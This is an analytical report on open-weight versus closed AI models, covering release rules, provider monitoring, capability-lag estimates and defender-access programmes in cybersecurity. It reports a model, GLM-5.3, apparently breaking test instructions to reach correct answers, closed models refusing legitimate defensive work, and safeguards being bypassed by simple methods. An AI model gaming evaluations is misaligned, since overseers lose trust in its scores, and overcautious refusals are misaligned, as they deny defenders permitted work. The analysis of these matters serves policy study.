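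The same tests would have different consequences for open and closed models. If testers find that a closed model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can filter requests, restrict the function to vetted scientists and watch for people who evade the filter. OpenAI, for example, offered ChatGPT Agent to the public while treating it as High. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on these protections because users can run the model without them. It has to show, as OpenAI tried to with gpt-oss, that the model isn't dangerous even after an attacker has modified it. Amodei's rule could therefore prevent developers from publishing the most capable models without banning open weights as a category. That would be justified if the danger is real, but the signatories had some reason to fear that tests would restrict openness in practice.

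Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he thought China might cooperate out of self-interest, at least to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks.

He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and can strengthen competition. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as a likely exception.

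### A scale of openness

A year before this exchange, Özcan and colleagues had proposed a more detailed arrangement, in which developers would open each model in proportion to its demonstrated safety. Most systems could stay open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing models that a credible standard classed as low-risk.

Özcan and colleagues suggested two ways to give limited access to a model that was above a safety threshold but still valuable to science. A developer could let researchers download the weights after checking their credentials, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to its large collection of health data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without getting a copy. They accepted that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world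 without access to those models.

The sandbox lets the developer monitor use of the model and withdraw access, but the developer loses both abilities once vetted users download the weights. Stricter checks and security rules would make a leak like LLaMA's less likely, but even one leak would be irreversible.

Özcan and colleagues wanted government safety institutes to help set the thresholds, with advice from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Their main evidence for common rules was an inconsistency between two companies. Anthropic had warned that its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't measure skill with pathogens. R1 was therefore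 not necessarily as dangerous as Opus 4, but nobody was required to check before DeepSeek published it.

The four positions differ most over the evidence they require and who judges it.

| Position | What decides whether a developer may publish the weights | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Danger after malicious fine-tuning, and the gain over existing open-weight models | OpenAI, with outside advice on its methods |
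| Özcan and colleagues | Credible evidence that the risks can be contained | Developers, following thresholds set with government institutes |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks | Not specified |
| The letter's signatories, at Microsoft | Rules tied to "real and demonstrated harms" | Not specified |

If a model did well in tests of biological weapons knowledge but no one had yet misused it, Amodei and Özcan would act on the test results. The signatories support testing, but they want rules to follow harms that have actually occurred. Seger and Kapoor had disagreed about this in 2023 and 2024, and the new proposals didn't settle it. Tests are a sound basis for rules only if high scores predict that a novice using the model would succeed in making a weapon.

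### What monitoring catches

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed evidence yet of the misuse a provider can detect. The 154-page report describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and propaganda (Anthropic, 2026). It contains five case studies of advanced biological research that could also have helped someone develop a weapon, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, someone asked Claude to help with work on making a virus more harmful, WDBO reported.

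McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that these users had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions on Claude and hidden the purpose of their research. Sign-up checks had failed to stop them, but monitoring later found them. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. It says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Anthropic could not have done any of this if the users had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

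The cases are much weaker evidence that monitoring prevented an attack. Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim they intended harm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Some may have wanted to hide legitimate research from a foreign company. Anthropic also can't count the people it failed to detect, so the five cases could be most of the problem or a small part of it.

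The cases also don't show what the scientists did after Anthropic banned them. They could have opened new accounts, gone to another provider or downloaded an open-weight model. Almost none of the misuse in the whole report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That makes it more plausible that an open-weight model could have replaced Claude, although general rankings can't establish this for a particular biological task.

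How much a provider achieves by monitoring and banning users depends on whether an open-weight model can do the same work. Suppose a provider catches and bans 40 of the 100 people using its hosted model for dangerous work. If no open-weight model can do that work, the provider has stopped 40 people. If one can, and 30 of the 40 switch to it, the provider has stopped only 10. People who expect monitoring may never use the service, so the provider will tend to catch those who are careless, see nothing wrong in what they are doing, or need something that only its model can do.

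Monitoring can still help after a suspect switches to an open-weight model, because it may already have revealed who the suspect is. The police can then investigate that person's purchases, laboratory and associates, whichever model the person uses next. A provider that identifies suspects early can therefore be useful even if its model is no better than one anyone can download. But the provider has to know its customers' real identities, and some customers will have concealed theirs.

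The law firm Mishcon de Reya made a related criticism of Anthropic's proposals. It found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but thought that restricting access would not stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities. Such actors are the most able to run an open-weight model without help.

### Control at the companies that host open models

After DeepSeek's success, Pan and Cheng (2025) argued in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that people could now run models on their own machines, where no one could detect misuse, enforce safeguards or check what the models were used for. They proposed taxing each model according to how much it could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, which would give developers a reason to add protections or restrict the most dangerous models.

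They are right about a model that runs entirely on its user's own hardware. But most people can't run the largest models that way, a problem *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, was by then at Hugging Face, and Dan Hendrycks was among her co-authors. The paper distinguishes release, which makes weights or other parts of a system available, from access, which depends on whether people can use them. Access requires enough computing power and money, software the user can operate, and a model that suits the task. A person with no technical training may get more from a closed model with a simple chat window than from a file of weights.

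Even when the largest models are openly released, the cost of hardware limits access to them. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running DeepSeek-V3 locally would take eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers. Even in compressed form, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight H100 chips at about $25,000 each.

The memory needed for a model's weights is easy to estimate. Multiply the number of weights by the number of bits used to store each one, then divide by eight to get bytes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at four bits each they take up

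2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone require 18 chips, which would cost about $450,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues give. Running a model tends to take about 20% more memory than storing it, which raises the total to 1,680 gigabytes, or 21 chips. Long conversations and many simultaneous users require still more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, about three times the 21-chip minimum.

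A user who can't buy the chips can rent them or pay a company that already runs the model, and these options leave different amounts of control.

| Where the open-weight model runs | Who can normally read the requests | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| On the service of a company that hosts the model | The host | The host |
| On chips rented from a cloud company | The user | The cloud company |
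| On the user's own chips | The user | Nobody |

A company that hosts Kimi K3 can filter requests, keep records and ban customers, much as Anthropic can with Claude. A cloud company that only rents out chips usually sees less, but it knows who is paying and can close the account. So a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model, but other companies can still monitor some of its use.

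Hosts of open-weight models have weaker control over their customers than a closed provider does, because a banned customer can go to another host. Someone Anthropic bans from Claude can't lawfully get the same model from an unrelated company that has downloaded it, whereas a user banned by one host of Kimi K3 can try others, perhaps in countries with different rules, and needs to find only one that doesn't monitor closely. Hosts could share warnings about dangerous customers, or governments could require them to monitor for certain kinds of misuse, but none of Amodei's three measures deals with hosts.

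When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, people could easily use it through a hosting service or privately. OpenAI's partners included Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's cloud service and Together AI, which can run the model for customers, and Ollama and LM Studio, whose software helps people run models on their own computers. OpenAI told developers that they might have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its service. Someone using the model alone can leave out the safeguards that a responsible host can add.

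Hosts matter less as smaller models become more capable. Most people can't run a model that needs eighteen chips, but gpt-oss-120b needs only one and gpt-oss-20b can run on a laptop. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. Someone could then download such a model and use it offline without any company seeing their requests.

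## How long the lead over open-weight models lasts

Defenders keep their head start only while closed models are ahead of open-weight ones, and banning a dangerous user is most effective while no downloadable model can do the same work. Most estimates in 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Researchers disagreed about whether the lag was shrinking, partly because they measured it differently.

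### How to compute a lag

To compute a lag, researchers choose a test, note an open-weight model's score, and look up when a closed model first did at least as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = D − T

where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had reached its score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines several hard benchmarks. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier.

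That figure measures how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, not how long open-weight developers will need to reach the best current closed model. Claude Fable 5 has already scored 60 on the same index.

Other tests give different lags for the same model. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives separate results for narrow tasks, which each test one hacking skill, and for "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on cyber ability and overall ability.

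| Who made the comparison | Ability | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two general results differ by almost three months because they combine different tests. AISI's two results differ because a model that can do most steps of a network attack separately may still fail to string them together, which may matter more to defenders. AISI couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

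DeepSeek's V4 Pro was further behind. On the narrow tasks, AISI found it comparable to a closed model five months older. V4 Pro did worse on a 32-step range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

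These comparisons give every model the same number of attempts or the same amount of text to work with, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget. AISI calculated that one long run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could try 71 times with V4 Pro. Extra attempts help only with steps the model sometimes gets right, but the lag at equal cost may still be shorter than the published figures.

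### Epoch AI's estimates of general ability

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, is now largely out of date. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. That estimate used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so comparing it with the 2024 estimate doesn't show how much the lag had shrunk. In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

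An average lead of three months over almost three years can include much longer waits, like the one after GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test built on unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open reasoning model, followed OpenAI's o1-preview by four months but did not catch up.

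Epoch's method also makes the lag look short. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It averaged the gaps between the two dates. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

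Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the stricter rule. The best closed models of December scored two to three points higher than K2.6. If the looser rule counted them as equal to K2.6, the lag would be two and a half months, measured from 5 February, when stronger closed models appeared.

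The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. If nobody did so before 28 May, K2.6's lag under the stricter rule would have passed six months by then. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average over the following months.

The difference in scores suggests an even longer lead. Epoch found that the best closed models were on average 8 points ahead, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. Correct calculations from Epoch's data can therefore give a lead of four, six or more than eight months.

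These figures don't apply to someone with one ordinary graphics card, who can't run the largest open-weight models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*. The same page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which gives some idea of how much the lag varies between skills.

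### Why one estimate rose and another fell

While Epoch's average rose from three months to four, AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had narrowed. In its internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, but by July 2026 AISI put the lag at four to seven months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used other organisations' data to report a general lag of four to eight months, which had also narrowed over two years.

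Both changes could be real, since one concerns general ability and the other hacking. The two analyses also cover different models, because Epoch's ended on 28 May, less than three weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model with the shortest lag in AISI's tests. Epoch also averages the lag over every day, including the long waits between releases, while AISI compares release dates.

Neither Epoch's one-month rise nor AISI's improvement is strong evidence of a trend. Epoch's rise is smaller than the two months that changing its own rule would have added. AISI's improvement depends on two recent models, one of which did noticeably worse on the ranges than the headline figure suggests. The two organisations' estimates for 2026 are fairly close, and they are a better basis for planning around a lag of several months than for forecasting whether it will grow or shrink.

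AISI warns that its results don't apply to other capabilities. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months in hacking, a government can't assume the same lag in helping someone work with a pathogen. Even a model's general reputation is a poor guide to its skill at hacking. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at difficult attacks, despite its strong results in programming.

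| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws fully exploited on ExploitBench, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed on a 32-step range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability. With safeguards on, those models would have been less likely to help customers, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

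### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

AISI also warned in July that its results couldn't show whether open-weight models would match the advances in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Those advances were some of the largest it had ever measured. If open-weight models had needed a year or more to match them, the case for a head start would have looked much stronger.

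Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. In late September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that similarly capable models now existed outside such programmes.

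Their clearest evidence was a test in which both models tried to exploit known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kumari (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

| Model | Successful attempts on ExploitBench | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56 of 410 | 13.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 | 12.2% |

The difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts would be ten per flaw. Attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, which makes such a small difference even less informative.

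Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days (about 4.2 months) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The weights came out two weeks later, which makes the interval about 143 days, or 4.7 months. The longer figure is the relevant one for someone who wanted to run the model without being monitored.

Anthropic, a competitor, ran this test. It wants governments to test capable models before release, and that proposal looks more urgent if a freely available Chinese model is as good at hacking as one Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. But Anthropic gains nothing commercially by telling customers that a cheaper rival has caught up. CAISI, which has no product to sell, separately estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of cyber tests, Kumari reports.

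A later estimate was less alarming. On 16 October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. That lag would place GLM-5.3, at its release, level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. This result is compatible with Anthropic's, because a model can match another on one kind of attack and still trail it across a wider set of tests. But it is a good reason not to treat 4.2 months as the lag for hacking in general.

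Some of GLM-5.3's scores may also be too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. If a model gets the right answer by breaking a test's rules, its score overstates the skill being tested, and the lag looks shorter than it is.

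GLM-5.3's improvement at developing exploits seems real. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had reported a similar increase. On a separate Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 fully succeeded at none.

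By August, Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models than Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 was well behind them on Z.ai's own ExploitBench results. Closed developers still had a lead, but the abilities of April's models were no longer scarce. That loss of scarcity matters more than the frontier's advance for Seger and colleagues, who wanted a fixed-capability target.

The size of the lead also depended on which models a person could use. The American models in CAISI's comparison included some available only to vetted users, while anyone could download GLM-5.3. Customers without special approval had versions of the closed models with safeguards that refused many hacking requests. For them, GLM-5.3 may have been the most capable hacking tool available, even though it was months behind the frontier.

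### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Distillation probably shortens the lag, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. If Graphistry is right, even a very new model can help a competitor catch up, but similar performance alone doesn't prove copying.

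Distillation should work less well for abilities that a provider refuses to sell, because a competitor can't train on answers it never receives. The Decoder says distillation may be why Kimi K3 did so badly at the hardest exploits. If so, advocates of structured access would have a stronger case, since filters and vetting would slow competitors as well as attackers.

GLM-5.3 makes that less reassuring, because Z.ai says it improved on GLM-5.2 through further training alone. Axios reported that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Developers can train a model this way without a stronger model's answers, as long as they can check whether each attempt worked. If Z.ai's account is complete, a crackdown on distillation would not have prevented the improvement over GLM-5.2, although distillation may have contributed to the base model.

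Scarce chips help preserve the lead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites an executive who thought the chip shortage was slowing Chinese laboratories. But Epoch's data show that these laboratories have done a lot with limited computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly an eleventh of its admittedly speculative estimate for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the Capabilities Index.

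Tighter export controls could still lengthen the lag, especially if the next advances need far more computation. They would be less effective at slowing a developer that follows a proven method, since the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Epoch's figures give no reason to think that controls alone would extend the lead from months to years.

Some of the apparent catching up may come from training aimed at benchmarks. Epoch says open-weight models tend to trail closed models by more on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, the true lag is longer than four months. In cybersecurity, training for the test is harder to separate from gaining real skill, because a model that practises finding flaws in realistic software may improve at both. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown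 flaws, so its ability isn't confined to benchmarks.

Closed developers can also have a longer lead than the public figures show. Epoch can only include models with enough public test results, and companies sometimes hold back their best models. If a company keeps a finished model private for three months and an open-weight competitor matches it four months after release, the published lag is four months, but the company had the capability seven months before its competitor. During the three private months, the company can warn defenders, and competitors can't distil the model because they can't query it.

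Holding back one model helps much less if another company releases a similar one. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI kept the weights private and could still monitor customers, but Anthropic alone could not decide how long the capability stayed out of public products.

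The lag may grow more if open-weight developers stop releasing their weights. Meta offered Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026, after years of releasing the weights of its Llama models. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, within 0.2 points of Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released twelve days after Muse Spark, scored 3.5 points lower. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, an open-weight model would have been about two months behind a leading closed one. Alibaba also offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service.

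Z.ai's two-week pause had a smaller effect, adding about a tenth to the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. If other developers adopted the practice and waited longer, defenders would gain more time. But the lag depends on the most capable developer still willing to publish its weights, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.3 four months after Meta decided to keep Muse Spark private.

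## What a head start achieved in cybersecurity

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their best hacking models to selected defenders before most attackers could get anything comparable. This was the first large test of the argument for lead time. Cybersecurity suits that argument well because a software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of users, and defenders can search for flaws with the same kind of model that attackers will have later. The head start lasted 143 days if it began when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and ended when people could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

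### Differential access

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon had described such a programme almost a year earlier, in a May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and coined the term "differential access" for it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) defines this as a strategy of shaping access to AI hacking capabilities to tilt the balance towards defence. The strategy depends on the gap between defenders and attackers. A developer that shows its model to nobody keeps it from attackers but leaves defenders no better off.

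The strategy therefore involves both managing and promoting access. Managing access means keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers, which was the purpose of Shevlane's controls. To promote access, somebody has to get useful capabilities to defenders and help them use them, which includes deciding whom to help first and paying for that help.

The 2025 report proposed a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", in which AI developers would work with organisations whose software many others depend on. Each organisation would use AI to find and fix flaws in its own code, and everyone who installed that code would benefit. Its examples included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All three later joined Anthropic's programme.

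### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing together with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as a differential access programme. Anthropic admitted a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The initial group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

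*Claude Mythos #2*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic gave participants $100 million in free use of the model, after which they would pay $25 to $125 per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash. Participants would share what they learned, and Anthropic promised to report on progress after 90 days.

Anthropic said it had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By late September, participants had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That count doesn't show how many flaws were repaired, and a repair protects people only after they install it.

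The participants' own accounts, which Epoch AI collected in June, are more informative about the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos and other leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Early access to a product that others wanted may have made these companies generous, although Mozilla did report a limitation.

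The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The poor result may reflect successful defence, because an attacker with the same model would presumably have found little too.

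### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI admitted a wider group of defenders than Anthropic did. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave those who qualified different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with enhanced hacking abilities. Ee and Kraprayoon note that OpenAI called this approach "controlled acceleration" and proposed to extend it to allied democracies over time, whereas Anthropic's first group was mostly large American firms.

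OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders early access to its models. Its Daybreak Red tier is for authorised work that resembles an attack, such as breaking into a client's systems to test them. In November 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and said all approved customers in the tier would get it over the following weeks. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

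OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes. They also used it to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 360 of them already known, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI said it had sent 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers with proposed repairs, but the maintainers still have to check each repair, and everyone who runs Linux has to install it.

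On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer. The company therefore restricts its newest model most tightly and loosens the restrictions as the model ages. This makes sense if the aim is to give defenders a head start, because an older model is closer in capability to what attackers can download. It fits less well with restricting every model above a fixed level of capability, since GPT-5.6 Cyber was still as able to build an attack as before.

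*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that both American companies kept their vetting in place, while Z.ai used vetting only for the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights.

### Hospitals, utilities and the use of the time

Ee and Kraprayoon supported Glasswing, but in June they warned that the time it gained could be wasted. They compared restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which saves lives mainly if people use the delay to make and distribute a vaccine. They argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning model access into protection for the organisations that needed it most.

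Their argument starts with the work that follows once a flaw is found. The developer has to write a fix and make sure it doesn't break other things, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024, disrupting airports around the world. The people who run the affected computers then have to test the fix again and find a time to install it. AI had so far sped up discovery much more than these later steps, so defenders could end up with more known flaws than they could fix.

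Glasswing's partners were among the organisations best able to cope. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often have old systems and little money for security, and they compete with banks for specialists. Ee and Kraprayoon think many of these organisations had escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce. Cheap AI could end that protection. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied group of customers, and AI developers don't know enough about running a hospital or a water plant.

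The two therefore wanted governments to organise the work, starting by deciding whom to help first. One criterion is reach, since a cloud provider that improves its own defences protects all its customers. Another is the harm an attack would do. On that basis they gave priority to energy, water, transport and communications, and suggested considering how long each service would take to recover. An electricity grid with good fail-safes might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

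The next task is to turn a general model into a tool that an operator can use safely. The American agency ARPA-H was spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems, and one team was building a simulated hospital for testing. Ee and Kraprayoon proposed doing the same for other sectors. Government agencies could also promise to buy tools that met a set standard, to give companies a reason to build them.

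Finally, somebody has to get the tools working on site. Ee and Kraprayoon suggested sending engineers to work alongside the operators, perhaps through a national service programme, and doing the same in allied countries. All this takes time to set up. Based on past trends, they expected open-weight models to trail the frontier by about eight months, but GLM-5.3's weights were released less than five months after Mythos Preview.

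They also acknowledged that restricted access delays the benefits of new models and creates a divide between organisations that have access and those that don't. It also makes a developer's claims hard to check, including Anthropic's claim about how dangerous Mythos was.

### Defenders whom the safeguards turned away

The safeguards on a hosted model can also block defenders, as they did when Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. The Indian Express reports that several security researchers and industry leaders had already complained that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 refused legitimate defensive work.

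This kind of mistake is hard to avoid. An investigator has to ask about the same software and actions as the intruder, so a filter that checks only the conversation can easily confuse the two. A provider can reduce the problem by vetting defenders beforehand, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Red. But a company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval, and many victims will never have thought of applying, whereas they can use a downloaded model without anyone's permission.

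Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded more broadly that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who calls this overstated. Delangue's company depends on open models, and one investigation can't show whether such models help defenders more than attackers overall. But it does show that safeguards have a drawback, which advocates of structured access have to weigh against the attacks that safeguards prevent.

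Advocates of structured access also have some evidence that closed models' safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues found in simulated tests that simple methods got round the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and other closed models have done worse. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google, unlike Z.ai, can still correct the models people are using.

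### Black October

About seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so many serious security incidents occurred within a few days that specialists named the month "Black October". Sundararajan's *Black October* lists the main ones. On 17 October, a researcher reported that certificates from the company eMudhra relied on weak keys, which could have let criminals impersonate legitimate websites. On 21 October, GitLab, which hosts software projects, fixed a flaw of the highest possible severity. The same day, attackers compromised a version of LiteLLM, a package that many AI systems use. Ee and Kraprayoon had cited an earlier attack on LiteLLM in June as an example of a shared weakness that governments should help protect against.

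The most serious incident, PHP2Shell, involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws affected versions going back more than ten years, and an attacker could use them to take control of a server.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early August | Researchers at the security company Calif find the flaws and build working attacks |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
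| 17 October | Observers see the earliest attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October | PHP's developers release repairs, and attempts multiply within hours |
| 24 October | WIRED reports that the PHP Foundation knows of no successful attack |
| 28 October | Reporters describe a breach of a network linked to the American government |

Closed models helped to find these flaws. Calif used OpenAI's models, under a programme called Patch the Planet, and human expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some people had known about the underlying problems since 2024 but thought they were too complicated to exploit. A Wiz researcher said that the problems had been too complicated only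 for human attackers.

Details of the flaws leaked before PHP's developers had finished the patch, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to four days before the patch was released. Amazon also detected attempts before the announcement but could not tell how the attackers had learned of the flaws. They may have used the leaked details or found the flaws themselves, with or without an open-weight model, so PHP2Shell is weak evidence about how much GLM-5.3 helped attackers.

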